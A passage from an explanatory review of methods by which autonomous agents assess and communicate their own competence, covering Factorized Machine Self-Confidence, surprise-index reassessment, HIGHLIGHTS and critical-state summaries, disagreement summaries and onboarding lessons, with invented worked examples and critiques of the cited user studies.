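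These claims come only from the company, which reports no accuracy figures and no tests of the statements with people. Knowing an agent's strategy is also only part of knowing its competence. For example, someone who learns that the agent avoids obstacles on slippery floors still doesn't know how often it reaches its goal there. Another project in the programme looked for moments in an agent's behaviour worth showing to people.

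### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

DARPA also helped fund Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework by Israelsen and colleagues that divides an agent's self-assessment into five factors. Their example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who doesn't know how the truck's software works has to decide whether to send it out. The software plans with a Markov decision process, like the warehouse robot that explained its detours.

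| Factor | What it measures | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the agent's formal task matches what the user wants | The user's preferences and the agent's states and rewards |
| Model quality | Whether the agent's model predicts what really happens | Logs of real runs |
| Solver quality | Whether the agent's plan is good enough for the task | Simulated returns of its planner and of a trusted one |
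| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan's results will meet the user's standard | Simulated returns and a required threshold |
| Past experience | How this agent and others did on similar tasks | Records of earlier attempts |

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for solver quality and outcome assessment. Alignment is harder because the agent has to rank outcomes as the user would, and its description of the task has to include everything the user cares about. Existing methods for inferring preferences could help with the ranking, but the researchers know of no technique that checks the description for omissions. If the designers left speed limits out of the description, for example, the truck could plan a route that is perfect by its own standard but breaks the law.

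To assess the quality of its model, the agent can calculate how probable its logged experiences would be if the model were right. A truck in a new town has no logs there, so it can't do this before its first delivery. Past experience from other trucks and related jobs could fill some of the gaps. For example, if high fuel prices make the gang give up a chase early, another company's truck may already have recorded this even though no model includes it.

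Solver quality compares the agent's planner with a slower one that has more time or computing power. Running the slower planner on every new job would remove the benefit of using a faster one, so Israelsen and colleagues ran it on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict its results on others. The agent simulates its own plan and compares the distribution of returns with the one predicted for the slower planner. A score of 1 means the planners do equally well, 0 means the agent's planner is much worse, and 2 means it is much better.

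Planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about equally well on a network with 13 junctions. On one with 45 junctions, planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 steps ahead. But a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83 there, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead, which a person who assumed that more planning always helps would not predict. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that looking a little way ahead made the truck hesitate and collect penalties for delay.

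### From simulated returns to a score

Outcome assessment starts from the return $R$ of each simulated run, which is the total reward the agent collects. The user sets a threshold $z^*$, the lowest acceptable return. The calculation then separates the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, $U$, from the average amount by which they fall short, $L$:

$$U = \mathbb{E}[\max(R-z^*,0)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[\max(z^*-R,0)], \qquad I_O = \frac{U-L}{U+L}.$$

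The score $I_O$ is 1 if no run falls short of the threshold and −1 if none exceeds it. Israelsen and colleagues also include a parameter that controls how steeply the score changes, which is 1 in this version.

The following robots and returns are invented:

| Robot | Returns in ten simulated runs | Threshold | Runs that reach it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 40, 40, 40, 30, 30, 20, 20, 10, −20, −50 | 0 | 8 | 0.53 |
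| Courier | The same | 30 | 5 | −0.70 |
| Gambler | 10 nine times, −90 once | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Coin | 10 five times, −10 five times | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, the courier's eight good runs exceed it by 230 in total and its two bad runs fall short by 70. The score is (230 − 70)/(230 + 70), or 0.53. With the same robot and simulations, raising the threshold to 30 reduces the total excess to 30 and increases the shortfall to 170. A self-assessment therefore means little to someone who doesn't know what standard the agent used.

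The gambler, which succeeds in nine runs out of ten, gets the same score as the coin, which succeeds in five. The score depends on the size of each gain and loss, so one disaster can cancel nine modest successes. This suits an owner who needs to avoid losing the robot, but not a customer who wants to know how often packages arrive. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different distributions can share a score, and they describe a variant that counts only how often runs reach the threshold. With this variant, the gambler scores 0.8 and the coin still scores 0.

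The outcome score also depends on the other factors. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, the road network was easy, but the truck's planner stopped before it found a good plan. Every simulated run ended below zero, so the outcome score was −1. The score was correct for this plan, but a dispatcher who saw only that score might blame the roads. With a solver-quality score as well, the dispatcher could trace the problem to the planner.

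### Reassessing during the task

An assessment made before departure can soon be out of date. Repeating it constantly takes a lot of computing, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, developed a method that reassesses only when something unexpected happens. Before it sets off, the agent simulates the task and stores a predicted distribution $p$ of what it will observe at each moment. It then compares each real observation $e$ with its prediction by a surprise index, the total probability of everything less likely than $e$:

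$$SI(e) = \int_{p(x)<p(e)} p(x)\,dx.$$

The index is lowest when the observation is most surprising, despite its name. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be 10 metres along its route, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of half a metre. If it is actually at 9.5 metres, the index is 0.32. At 9 metres the index is 0.046, just below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used. When the index falls below the threshold, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its current position, using its new observations, and reports a new score.

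They tested this on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made it drift off course. The robot headed for the destination with the highest outcome score. In half of the tests, all the obstacles moved after 10 steps, and the robot could detect the change only through a sensor with a range of 10 squares.

With 100 attempts per method, the robot that could reassess itself made significantly more deliveries in the changing world than one that assessed itself only at the start or one that chose a destination at random. In the unchanging world, reassessing had no advantage over assessing once.

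In another test, Conlon and colleagues added obstacles and later removed them, or did the reverse. The robot's average confidence followed both kinds of change. After the first change, the two conditions differed with a t-value of 27.7 over 100 runs each. If the test compared runs in pairs, the gap was about 2.8 standard deviations, and almost every pair would have differed in the right direction. However, a change between many obstacles and none is easy to detect. Conlon and colleagues also don't report how often the robot missed a change or reassessed unnecessarily.

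A fuller version, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), uses the surprise index to measure model quality. It computes the index for each coordinate of the robot's position and takes the lowest value. In simulation, this value averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when it didn't, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path.

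These differences are large, but 0.88 is suspiciously high. If the predictions had the right spread, the index for one coordinate would average 0.5, and the lowest of several would average less. The robot's predictions were probably much too wide, which prevents false alarms but can also hide small changes. With the right spread and a threshold of 0.05, three independent coordinates would set off a false alarm in 14% of checks.

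False alarms waste time because each one triggers a reassessment, which took 46 seconds on a job that allowed 60 seconds of driving. Checking the index took only 0.003 seconds. Each reassessment used only ten simulated runs, so even if all ten succeed, the true success rate in the simulator could plausibly be as low as 74%.

Conlon and colleagues found that a more sensitive trigger for reassessment made the robot's reports more accurate but required more computation. They measured accuracy by how closely the reports matched those the robot would have given if it had reassessed constantly. Because this measure compares the robot's reports with other reports from the same robot, a robot with a badly wrong model could still score perfectly.

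### What people do with a robot's report

Israelsen and colleagues summarise a study in which 255 online workers acted as dispatchers for the doughnut truck, approving or cancelling each delivery after seeing a map of it. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little if they cancelled. Those who saw both the outcome and solver-quality reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

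These people also trusted the planner slightly more on average. The average can't show whether trust matched the truck's abilities, because trust may have risen just as much on the deliveries the truck couldn't make. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless take the small size of the rise as a sign that trust did match the truck's abilities and that the reports didn't simply impress people.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online workers guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. At any time, they could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the mission. Debris knocked a self-driving robot off course, and a crater ended the mission whoever was driving. Each person did some tasks with a report from the robot, such as "good confidence", and others without one. The report was based on 100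 simulated runs for some people, while the experimenters chose it at random for others. About half of the robots drove well, and the rest made a random move about half the time.

Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report it as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic implies about 0.15. The tests also treat repeated tasks by the same person as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

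People also aborted more missions when they saw a report, so the drop in failures may not have raised the team's score. The team started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each move the person made. Aborting therefore scored better on average than letting the robot drive only if the robot would have failed more than 60% of the time. The paper doesn't report the final scores, so we can't tell whether the extra aborts were worthwhile.

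People drove more themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence and left more of the driving to it when it reported good or very good confidence. But Conlon and colleagues noticed that people tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Judging by the figures, each person did about eight tasks, half of them without a report, so people had little chance to discover that a robot's reports were random. Conlon and colleagues also left the random reports out of their analysis of failures, and part of the benefit could come from any report that makes people more careful.

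Trust ratings were slightly higher with simulation-based reports, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for trust in the robot's capability and 0.25 for trust in its reliability), although the abstract describes small increases in trust. Working with a robot that drove well raised both ratings by about one standard deviation, so people's trust depended much more on how the robot drove than on its report.

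The wording of the reports may have misled some people. The reports labelled a score between −0.25 and 0.25 "fair", which the instructions explained as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. The invented gambler, which succeeds nine times out of ten, would also be labelled "fair". The robot's reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a crater and −1 for each move. If successful runs took 30 moves and failed runs took 10, a robot with a score of zero would reach the goal 61% of the time.

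In *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) describe an online navigation study that may draw on the same participants. They report better performance, better-informed choices of when to let the robot drive, and increased trust. Israelsen and colleagues also cite the 2024 work with a real robot as showing similar benefits for people, but Conlon and colleagues describe the human part of that work as a small demonstration.

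### When the agent's model is wrong

Outcome assessment is based on the agent's own model of the world. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of its simulations, but its model doesn't include ice, which is present on one day in five and always makes it fail. The robot reports a 95% chance of success every day but succeeds on only 76% of days. Even someone who knows the true average can't tell from these reports which days not to use the robot. Running more simulations would make the 95% estimate more precise but no more accurate, because none of them would include ice.

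Something like this may have happened in the 2022 navigation study. Conlon and colleagues describe basing every simulation-based report on simulations of the good driver. If so, the robots that moved at random also reported a good driver's confidence. The 2023 tests were easier for the robot, because its model had exactly the right rules of movement and only its map went out of date.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. One response is assumption-alignment tracking (Cao and colleagues, 2023), which monitors whether the designers' assumptions behind a robot's software hold as it works. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex agent rests on a huge number of assumptions and that nobody can know in advance which will matter. A broken assumption also doesn't always lead to failure, since another unexpected event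 may offset it.

Out-of-distribution detection does not require a list of the assumptions. A detector compares what the agent encounters with its training data or its predictions and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The surprise index is one such detector. In the 2024 simulations, it fell sharply on rough ground that the robot could not sense and its model did not include.

An alarm doesn't measure how likely the agent now is to succeed. In the tests where confidence fell correctly, the robot could sense the rough ground and the wall and added them to its model. If the robot can't sense the rough ground, a new simulation will still have a smooth floor and may well return the same high score. The agent would then do better to report that its score is no longer reliable, so that a person can take over. Some systems reduce their own autonomy in such cases.

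Unfamiliar conditions also don't necessarily make an agent less competent. As Israelsen and colleagues point out, a truck that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies just as well. If a detector raised an alarm at every new cargo, people would learn to ignore it. However, a robot that monitors only its position may not detect that its cargo is overheating. It would also detect rough ground only after reaching it, whereas the 2023 robot checked for unexpected obstacles within its sensor's range, which gave it time to choose another destination.

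A robot's self-assessment can also be assessed. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, trained a second model on four features to judge how far to trust a robot's first estimate. In a simulated navigation task and a task with a robot arm, the second model matched standard rescaling methods at correcting calibration. It also separated successes from failures very well, even where the first estimate did so poorly. Rescaling alone can't do this because it leaves the order of the cases essentially unchanged, whereas the second model uses additional information. But the second model must learn from past successes and failures, so a new kind of failure can mislead it too.

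## Showing what a sequential agent can do through selected behaviour

A program can show people what an agent actually does, which a self-assessment score can't, by playing short clips of a few moments from its recorded behaviour. It selects only a few because a driverless car or a game-playing agent takes thousands of actions, and most of them reveal little. Overall statistics aren't enough either. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that a passenger who knows a car has driven a million miles without an accident still can't tell which situations it handles badly. The choice of clips matters a great deal because the person has to infer the rest of the agent's behaviour from them.

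### The moments with the most at stake

Most of these methods are for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many such agents estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward they can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and then continue as usual. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, uses these estimates to find moments when the choice of action matters. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

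$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The following values for a driverless car are invented:

| Situation | Brake | Change lane | Keep going | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 49 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 40 | 38 | −100 | 140 | 2 |
| The exit is coming up | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The car's choice of action hardly matters on the empty road, but when the car ahead brakes, one of the actions leads to a crash. HIGHLIGHTS keeps a set number of the most important states and shows each one with the moments before and after it. If there is room for only one clip, HIGHLIGHTS shows the car ahead braking.

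The last column uses a later version of the formula, which suits agents with redundant actions. In one version of Pacman, the agent has nine actions, but the game turns the diagonal moves into ordinary ones. Agents often ignore these redundant moves and give them low values, so the value of the worst action is not very informative. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions for that game. For the car, this version would show the exit first and might leave out the braking car, because changing lane is almost as good as braking.

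A summary can also include several clips of nearly the same situation. Suppose the recorded drives include three cars that brake hard, with importance 140, 138 and 135. A three-clip summary would show all three and leave out the exit. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also measures how similar the states are and avoids near-duplicates, so it could show one braking car, the exit and something else. The person sees more kinds of situation but loses a clue about how common each one is.

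In the original HIGHLIGHTS study, people watched summaries of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) report in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped viewers judge the agents' relative skill better than other summaries did. They also note that HIGHLIGHTS tends to select an agent's best performance, which makes it less suitable for finding weaknesses.

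### Critical states

Huang and colleagues wanted people to decide whether to use a robot at all and, if they did, when to take over from it. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well, judging by the agent's own estimates:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. For the invented car, the difference is about 47 when the car ahead brakes, 27 at the exit and 0.3 on the empty road, so the first two situations are critical at a threshold of 20.

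Huang and colleagues also define critical states without using action values. Under this definition, a state is critical if the agent nearly always chooses the same few actions there. This works only if the agent acts more or less randomly when the choice doesn't matter, so they trained their agents with a method that rewards randomness.

Suppose a car treats stopping as critical at red lights, for pedestrians on a crosswalk, and at empty crosswalks. The empty crosswalk is a false positive, and it might put a passenger off using the car. Another passenger might accept the car but notice that none of the clips shows a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. That omission is a false negative, and this passenger would know to take over in that situation.

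To test whether people notice such problems, Huang and colleagues gave 72 online workers made-up sets of critical states for the video game Pong. Five groups each saw a set that was either correct or had one kind of fault, and a sixth group learned only that the agent won 95% of the time. People who saw the agent take a wrong action trusted it much less than those who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001). False positives and false negatives did not significantly reduce trust. People who saw sets with these faults tended to take over more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Even among those who saw the correct set, almost half took over in a situation much like one they had just seen the agent handle well.

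The main study used two driving agents. The better-trained agent crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each agent, a minute of each agent's driving, or each agent's behaviour in random states. Those who saw critical states said they would take over from the worse agent significantly more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups made no significant distinction. Critical states had only a weak advantage in trust ratings (p = 0.1).

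This is good evidence that critical states help people tell which agent is better. It is weaker evidence of where people expected each agent to fail, because Huang and colleagues combined the answers for seven critical situations. People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take over from either agent, so the clips made them trust both agents more as well as helping them tell the two apart.

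Huang and colleagues leave open whether people should trust an agent that performs well but has implausible critical states. They suspect people shouldn't, because such an agent probably hasn't learned what matters in the task and will fail in unfamiliar conditions. At least two of the worse driving agent's critical states were false positives, which fits their suspicion, but a single pair of agents is too little evidence to confirm it. An agent's value estimates can also be wrong without affecting its choice of action. A better test would check whether, among many agents that perform equally well in training, those with implausible critical states do worse in new conditions.

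### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

Sequeira and Gervasio selected clips in more varied ways, which they call interestingness elements. Their program analyses the agent's history for four kinds of information:

| What it looks for | How it finds it |
|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | Counts how often the agent was in each |
| Certain and uncertain decisions | Measures how evenly the agent spread its choices over the available actions |
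| Favourable and adverse situations | Finds states whose estimated value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that followed |
| Sequences | Finds a likely path from an adverse situation to a favourable one |

Only the last two use the agent's value estimates. The first two need just a log of situations and actions.

The test used clips of three agents playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. The second detected cars from so far away that it became too cautious, and reached level 2.0. The third received such a large penalty for dying in the river that it never learned to cross, so it never got past level 1.

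Sequeira and Gervasio analysed the answers of 77 online workers, who thought they were watching human players. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, and each summary showed all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. The table shows how far people's ratings of the agents were from the agents' relative performance, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

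| Clips | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from adverse to favourable | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The paper gives no margins of error for these distances, so small differences mean little, but some differences are large. People who saw clips of frequent situations judged correctly which agents could reach advanced levels but were very wrong about which ones needed help. Clips of infrequent situations had the opposite effect, and a mixture of the two worked well for both questions. People who saw only adverse situations underestimated the best agent and thought the third agent's limitations were much like the others'.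 People who saw one clip of each kind were the least confident and often wrong, perhaps because three of the six clips showed rare situations or uncertain decisions.

None of the summary types revealed that the third agent's main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. People thought it needed practice everywhere. The clips may have been too similar, since an agent that never enters the river behaves much the same in all of them.

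The scoring of this question was also flawed. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the regions where people thought an agent needed practice with the regions where it died. The third agent never died in the river because it never jumped in, so anyone who correctly chose the river would have lost points. The score also left out lives lost by running out of moves, which accounted for 70% of the second agent's losses. A count of failures can therefore miss a weakness if the agent avoids the situations that would expose it, or if the weakness only slows the agent down.

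### Finding the conditions behind the behaviour

With DARPA funding, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the approach to agents based on neural networks. They computed five measures at every step:

- **Value** is the agent's estimate of its future reward.
- **Confidence** is high when the agent strongly favours a few actions.
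- **Goal conduciveness** is how fast the value is rising or falling.
- **Incongruity** is the difference between what the agent expected and what it then received and expects next.
- **Riskiness** is the gap between the best and worst actions. Their agent didn't estimate action values, so they used the gap between the probabilities of its two likeliest actions.

All five come from the agent's internal values, though incongruity also uses the reward it received. The agent commanded troops in the strategy game StarCraft II and had to destroy an enemy building. In 1,000 games with different starting conditions, it succeeded in 36%, lost all its troops in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

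Sequeira and colleagues used a program to group games in which the measures changed in similar ways over time, without telling it what had happened in them. The seven resulting groups corresponded to recognisable conditions. The largest groups differed in the type of infantry the agent started with. In the two groups where the agent gained aircraft, its average value was about zero on a scale from −1 to 1, while in the others it was between −0.39 and −0.71. In the three groups where it gained tanks, its confidence was low and its troops tended to wander afterwards, so a person could reasonably conclude that it hadn't learned to use tanks.

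They then trained a second model to predict each measure from 529 features of the game, such as the troops' health and their distance from the target. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it, to find which features mattered most. For value, these included the distance to the enemy building and the health of both armies. They also used SHAP to examine single moments. In one game, the agent's confidence in its aircraft suddenly dropped when the aircraft turned away from the building to help the ground troops, and the SHAP attributions reflected this change.

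The second model predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity too poorly to use. Its accuracy on the other measures may be overstated, because Sequeira and colleagues split individual time steps at random into training and test data, so a test step could come a moment after a nearly identical training step from the same game. SHAP explains what raises the agent's estimate of its prospects, which may not be what raises its actual chance of success. Sequeira and colleagues did no user study, so it's unknown whether people could use these results to predict where the agent would fail.

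### Comparing agents

Two good agents may rate the same states as important and act the same way in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries will then look alike even if the agents behave quite differently elsewhere. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 29 works that summarise policies, but only two of them compare agents.

One of the two is by Amitai and Amir (2022), who in *I Don't Think So* introduced an algorithm that looks for disagreements. It runs one agent and, at every step, checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the second agent goes its own way for a few steps while the program records both paths. It then returns to the first agent's path until the next disagreement. Afterwards the agents swap roles. The importance of a disagreement is

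$$|V(s_1) - V(s_2)|,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states the two agents end up in, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and they end up in the same place, the disagreement has no importance. If both agents rate the first end state at 0.9 and the second at 0.3, its importance is 1.2.

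Because importance is calculated from the sum of both agents' estimates, strong disagreements can score zero. Suppose each agent rates its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. Both states then total 1.2, so the importance is zero. The summary will therefore favour disagreements where both agents eventually rate the same end state higher, and may omit those where their estimates remain furthest apart.

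In the first study, 74 online workers tried to choose the better Frogger agent in each of three pairs. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreement summaries chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. One reason seems to have been a single HIGHLIGHTS clip in which the best agent jumped back and forth between logs and looked indecisive.

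In the second study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. The advantage of disagreement summaries was much less clear here. They did significantly better in one comparison (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane, and chance can have a large effect with only five clips.

Septon and colleagues also studied what agents prioritise. They combined clips with reward decomposition, which splits an action value into parts, one for each kind of reward:

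$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

For a driving agent, the parts might be rewards for speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. A bar chart explains a single decision by showing how much each part contributes. People saw either HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly sampled ones, with or without bars, and judged which of two goals the agent prioritised. After exclusions, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pacman agents.

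The bars helped in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped more than random clips only for Pacman (p = 0.002), and adding HIGHLIGHTS states to the bars did not significantly improve results overall. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were nearly equal. For a driving agent that valued speed slightly more than changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS states, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS states alone and 18% with neither. But the uncertainty ranges for 55% and 44% overlap widely.

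People can know an agent's priorities without knowing how competent it is, since an agent that values speed may drive well or badly. But priorities can still explain a weakness. The clips didn't show people why the third Frogger agent never jumped onto a log, and a bar for dying in the river might have.

### Summaries in words

A person who watches clips has to find the pattern in them. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to find the pattern instead. The program recorded 50 runs of an agent in a small grid world, translated what the agent saw and did into sentences, and had GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated model, summarise the agent's behaviour. It generated ten summaries and picked one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

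Six researchers with experience of reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the points the researchers made, and the researchers judged 82% of the generated points correct, with partial matches counting half. Some generated summaries included weaknesses. One described an agent that reacted only to nearby objects, and another an agent that took unnecessary turns among closely spaced obstacles. But one overstated an agent's competence, describing it as finishing quickly with nearly the maximum reward, although it failed in 7% of 500 test runs.

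In a user study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text summary to a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. People then tried to match a text or video summary to one of three agents. The abstract claims that the text matched or surpassed the videos, but the differences weren't significant for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39) and didn't all favour the same format. For one agent, the text made people significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. As with explanations of single answers, people's preference for a summary is weak evidence of what they learned from it.

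People can match a summary to an agent, or choose the better of two agents, without knowing when an agent fails. To choose the better one, they can simply notice which looks clumsier. The evidence for HIGHLIGHTS and disagreement summaries therefore mostly concerns whether people can rank agents by skill or tell them apart. Clips of adverse or rare situations are better suited to revealing weaknesses, but people also need to see ordinary behaviour. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding overall performance figures and a short note on what each clip shows, so that people don't mistake a rare failure for a common one.

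### Situations the agent misjudges

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states rely on the agent's own estimates to decide what a person should see. Suppose the invented car meets a pedestrian where there is no crosswalk:

| | Brake | Change lane | Keep going | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's estimates | 49 | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| The true values | 45 | 10 | −100 | 145 |

The car keeps going and hits the pedestrian. By the car's estimates, this moment matters no more than driving on an empty road, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves it out. The person sees the car brake safely behind other cars and may well assume it also brakes for pedestrians.

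These methods can still reveal a mistake in a situation that the agent treats as important. If the agent estimates the value of braking at 50 and of speeding up at 100 when the car ahead stops, the clip will show it speeding up. The Pong study suggests that people respond strongly to such clips. But when the agent wrongly treats a situation as unimportant, the only sign of the mistake is that the situation is missing from the clips, and people in the study responded weakly at most when a critical state was missing.

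Huang and colleagues expect people to take over in any critical situation that they haven't seen the agent handle. This rule is sensible when the clips cover everything the agent treats as critical. But if there is only room for ten clips, a person can't tell whether a situation is missing because the agent misjudges it or because ten others ranked higher.

Other ways of choosing clips depend less on the agent's judgement. A disagreement summary could show the accident if the second car brakes for the pedestrian, because a few steps later the first car has crashed and both agents' estimates probably reflect that. It can't reveal a mistake that both agents make. Incongruity would also rise sharply at the crash, because the result would be far worse than the agent predicted. However, low incongruity doesn't mean that an agent is competent, because an agent can correctly predict that it will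 lose. In StarCraft II, incongruity averaged about zero, although the agent won only 36% of its games.

Random selection doesn't use the agent's estimates, but it seldom finds rare failures. If the car spends one step in a thousand near such pedestrians, five randomly chosen moments have about a 0.5% chance of including one. A language model can read many more steps, but it can find the pedestrian only if the sentences it receives mention one. None of these methods can show a situation that never came up while the program was recording. To see how the agent would handle it, a person or program has to create it, as Verma and colleagues' algorithm did in its simulator.

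## Teaching people an agent's strengths and weaknesses before they use it

People who watch clips of an agent's behaviour have to work out for themselves what the clips have in common. A developer who already knows where the agent fails can instead tell people before they start using it. Researchers call this onboarding.

The simplest lesson is to tell people the agent's overall accuracy. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites a finding by Yin and colleagues that this figure affects people's trust, but that the effect fades quickly once they see the agent at work. The figure also doesn't help people decide which answers to override. A fuller lesson might include worked examples, rules for when to use the agent, descriptions of its typical failures or a warning about a known limit.

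### Which weaknesses are worth teaching

A good agent may still have dozens of small weaknesses, and people can remember only a few. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing among them. For a group of cases $G$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in } G}{\text{all errors}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in } G}{\text{right answers in } G}.$$

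For the example agent from the first section, type B has a coverage of 83% and an error ratio of 1. A group containing every case would have a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of 0.25, and a lesson about it would teach people only that the agent is sometimes wrong.

Neither measure accounts for how well people do without the agent. Stringham and colleagues treat an error ratio of 0.5, where the agent is wrong in one case out of three, as high enough to teach. If people working alone are right only half the time on those cases, teaching them to avoid the agent will make them less accurate.

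Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, add that a description should be simple, concern a common or serious failure, and help people decide what to do instead. They also explain that developers may leave known failures unfixed because fixing one can cause others, and because the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find.

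### Choosing examples that correct a person's habits

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag's method, the forerunner of IntegrAI, starts from a model of how people learn from examples. A person has some existing habit $g_0$ for deciding when to rely on the agent. After studying an example $z_i$, they apply its lesson to any new case $z$ that is similar enough, and otherwise follow their habit:

$$r(z) = \begin{cases} \text{vote of the similar examples} & \text{if } K(z, z_i) > \gamma_i \text{ for some } i \\ g_0(z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

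Here $r(z) = 1$ means the person relies on the agent, $K$ measures similarity, and $\gamma_i$ sets how far the lesson of example $i$ extends. More similar examples get more weight in the vote.

The algorithm needs past cases with known answers and an estimate of how often people get each one wrong. It labels each case with the better choice, the person or the agent. It then finds the example and the value of $\gamma$ that would most reduce the person's errors, adds them to the lesson, and repeats. An optional condition requires that all the cases near an example, or a set share of them, have the same better choice.

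The best example to show people depends on what they already do, as with IntegrAI's rules. Someone who always overrides the example agent needs to learn to accept its answers on type A, while someone who always accepts its answers needs to learn to override them on type B.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that this step-by-step choice achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest reduction in errors possible with a lesson of the same length. They assume that every region is perfectly consistent and that people learn exactly as the model describes.

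They also tested the method on simulated learners who relied too much on an agent less accurate than themselves. Without teaching, these learners were 16.7 percentage points less accurate than an ideal decision-maker. Teaching them with thirty examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points. The gap was 6.9 points when the algorithm didn't know how the learners used the agent, and 13.5 when it didn't know where they made mistakes. Knowing where people make mistakes is therefore more important for a teacher than knowing how they currently use the agent.

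### Half the participants found the lesson

The experiment with real people used questions about Wikipedia passages. One of the best-performing systems had only a few small regions of error, so Mozannar and colleagues simulated an agent instead. They sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as films and football, and made the agent always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, which is about the easiest pattern of errors to learn.

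Fifty online workers went through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered a question or let the agent answer it, and then saw the correct answer and the agent's. They were then shown two contrasting examples and the most important words in the region, and wrote down a rule in their own words. After the teaching examples, they answered 15 test questions without feedback, with their rules still on the screen. They could hand a question to the agent but couldn't see its answer first, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

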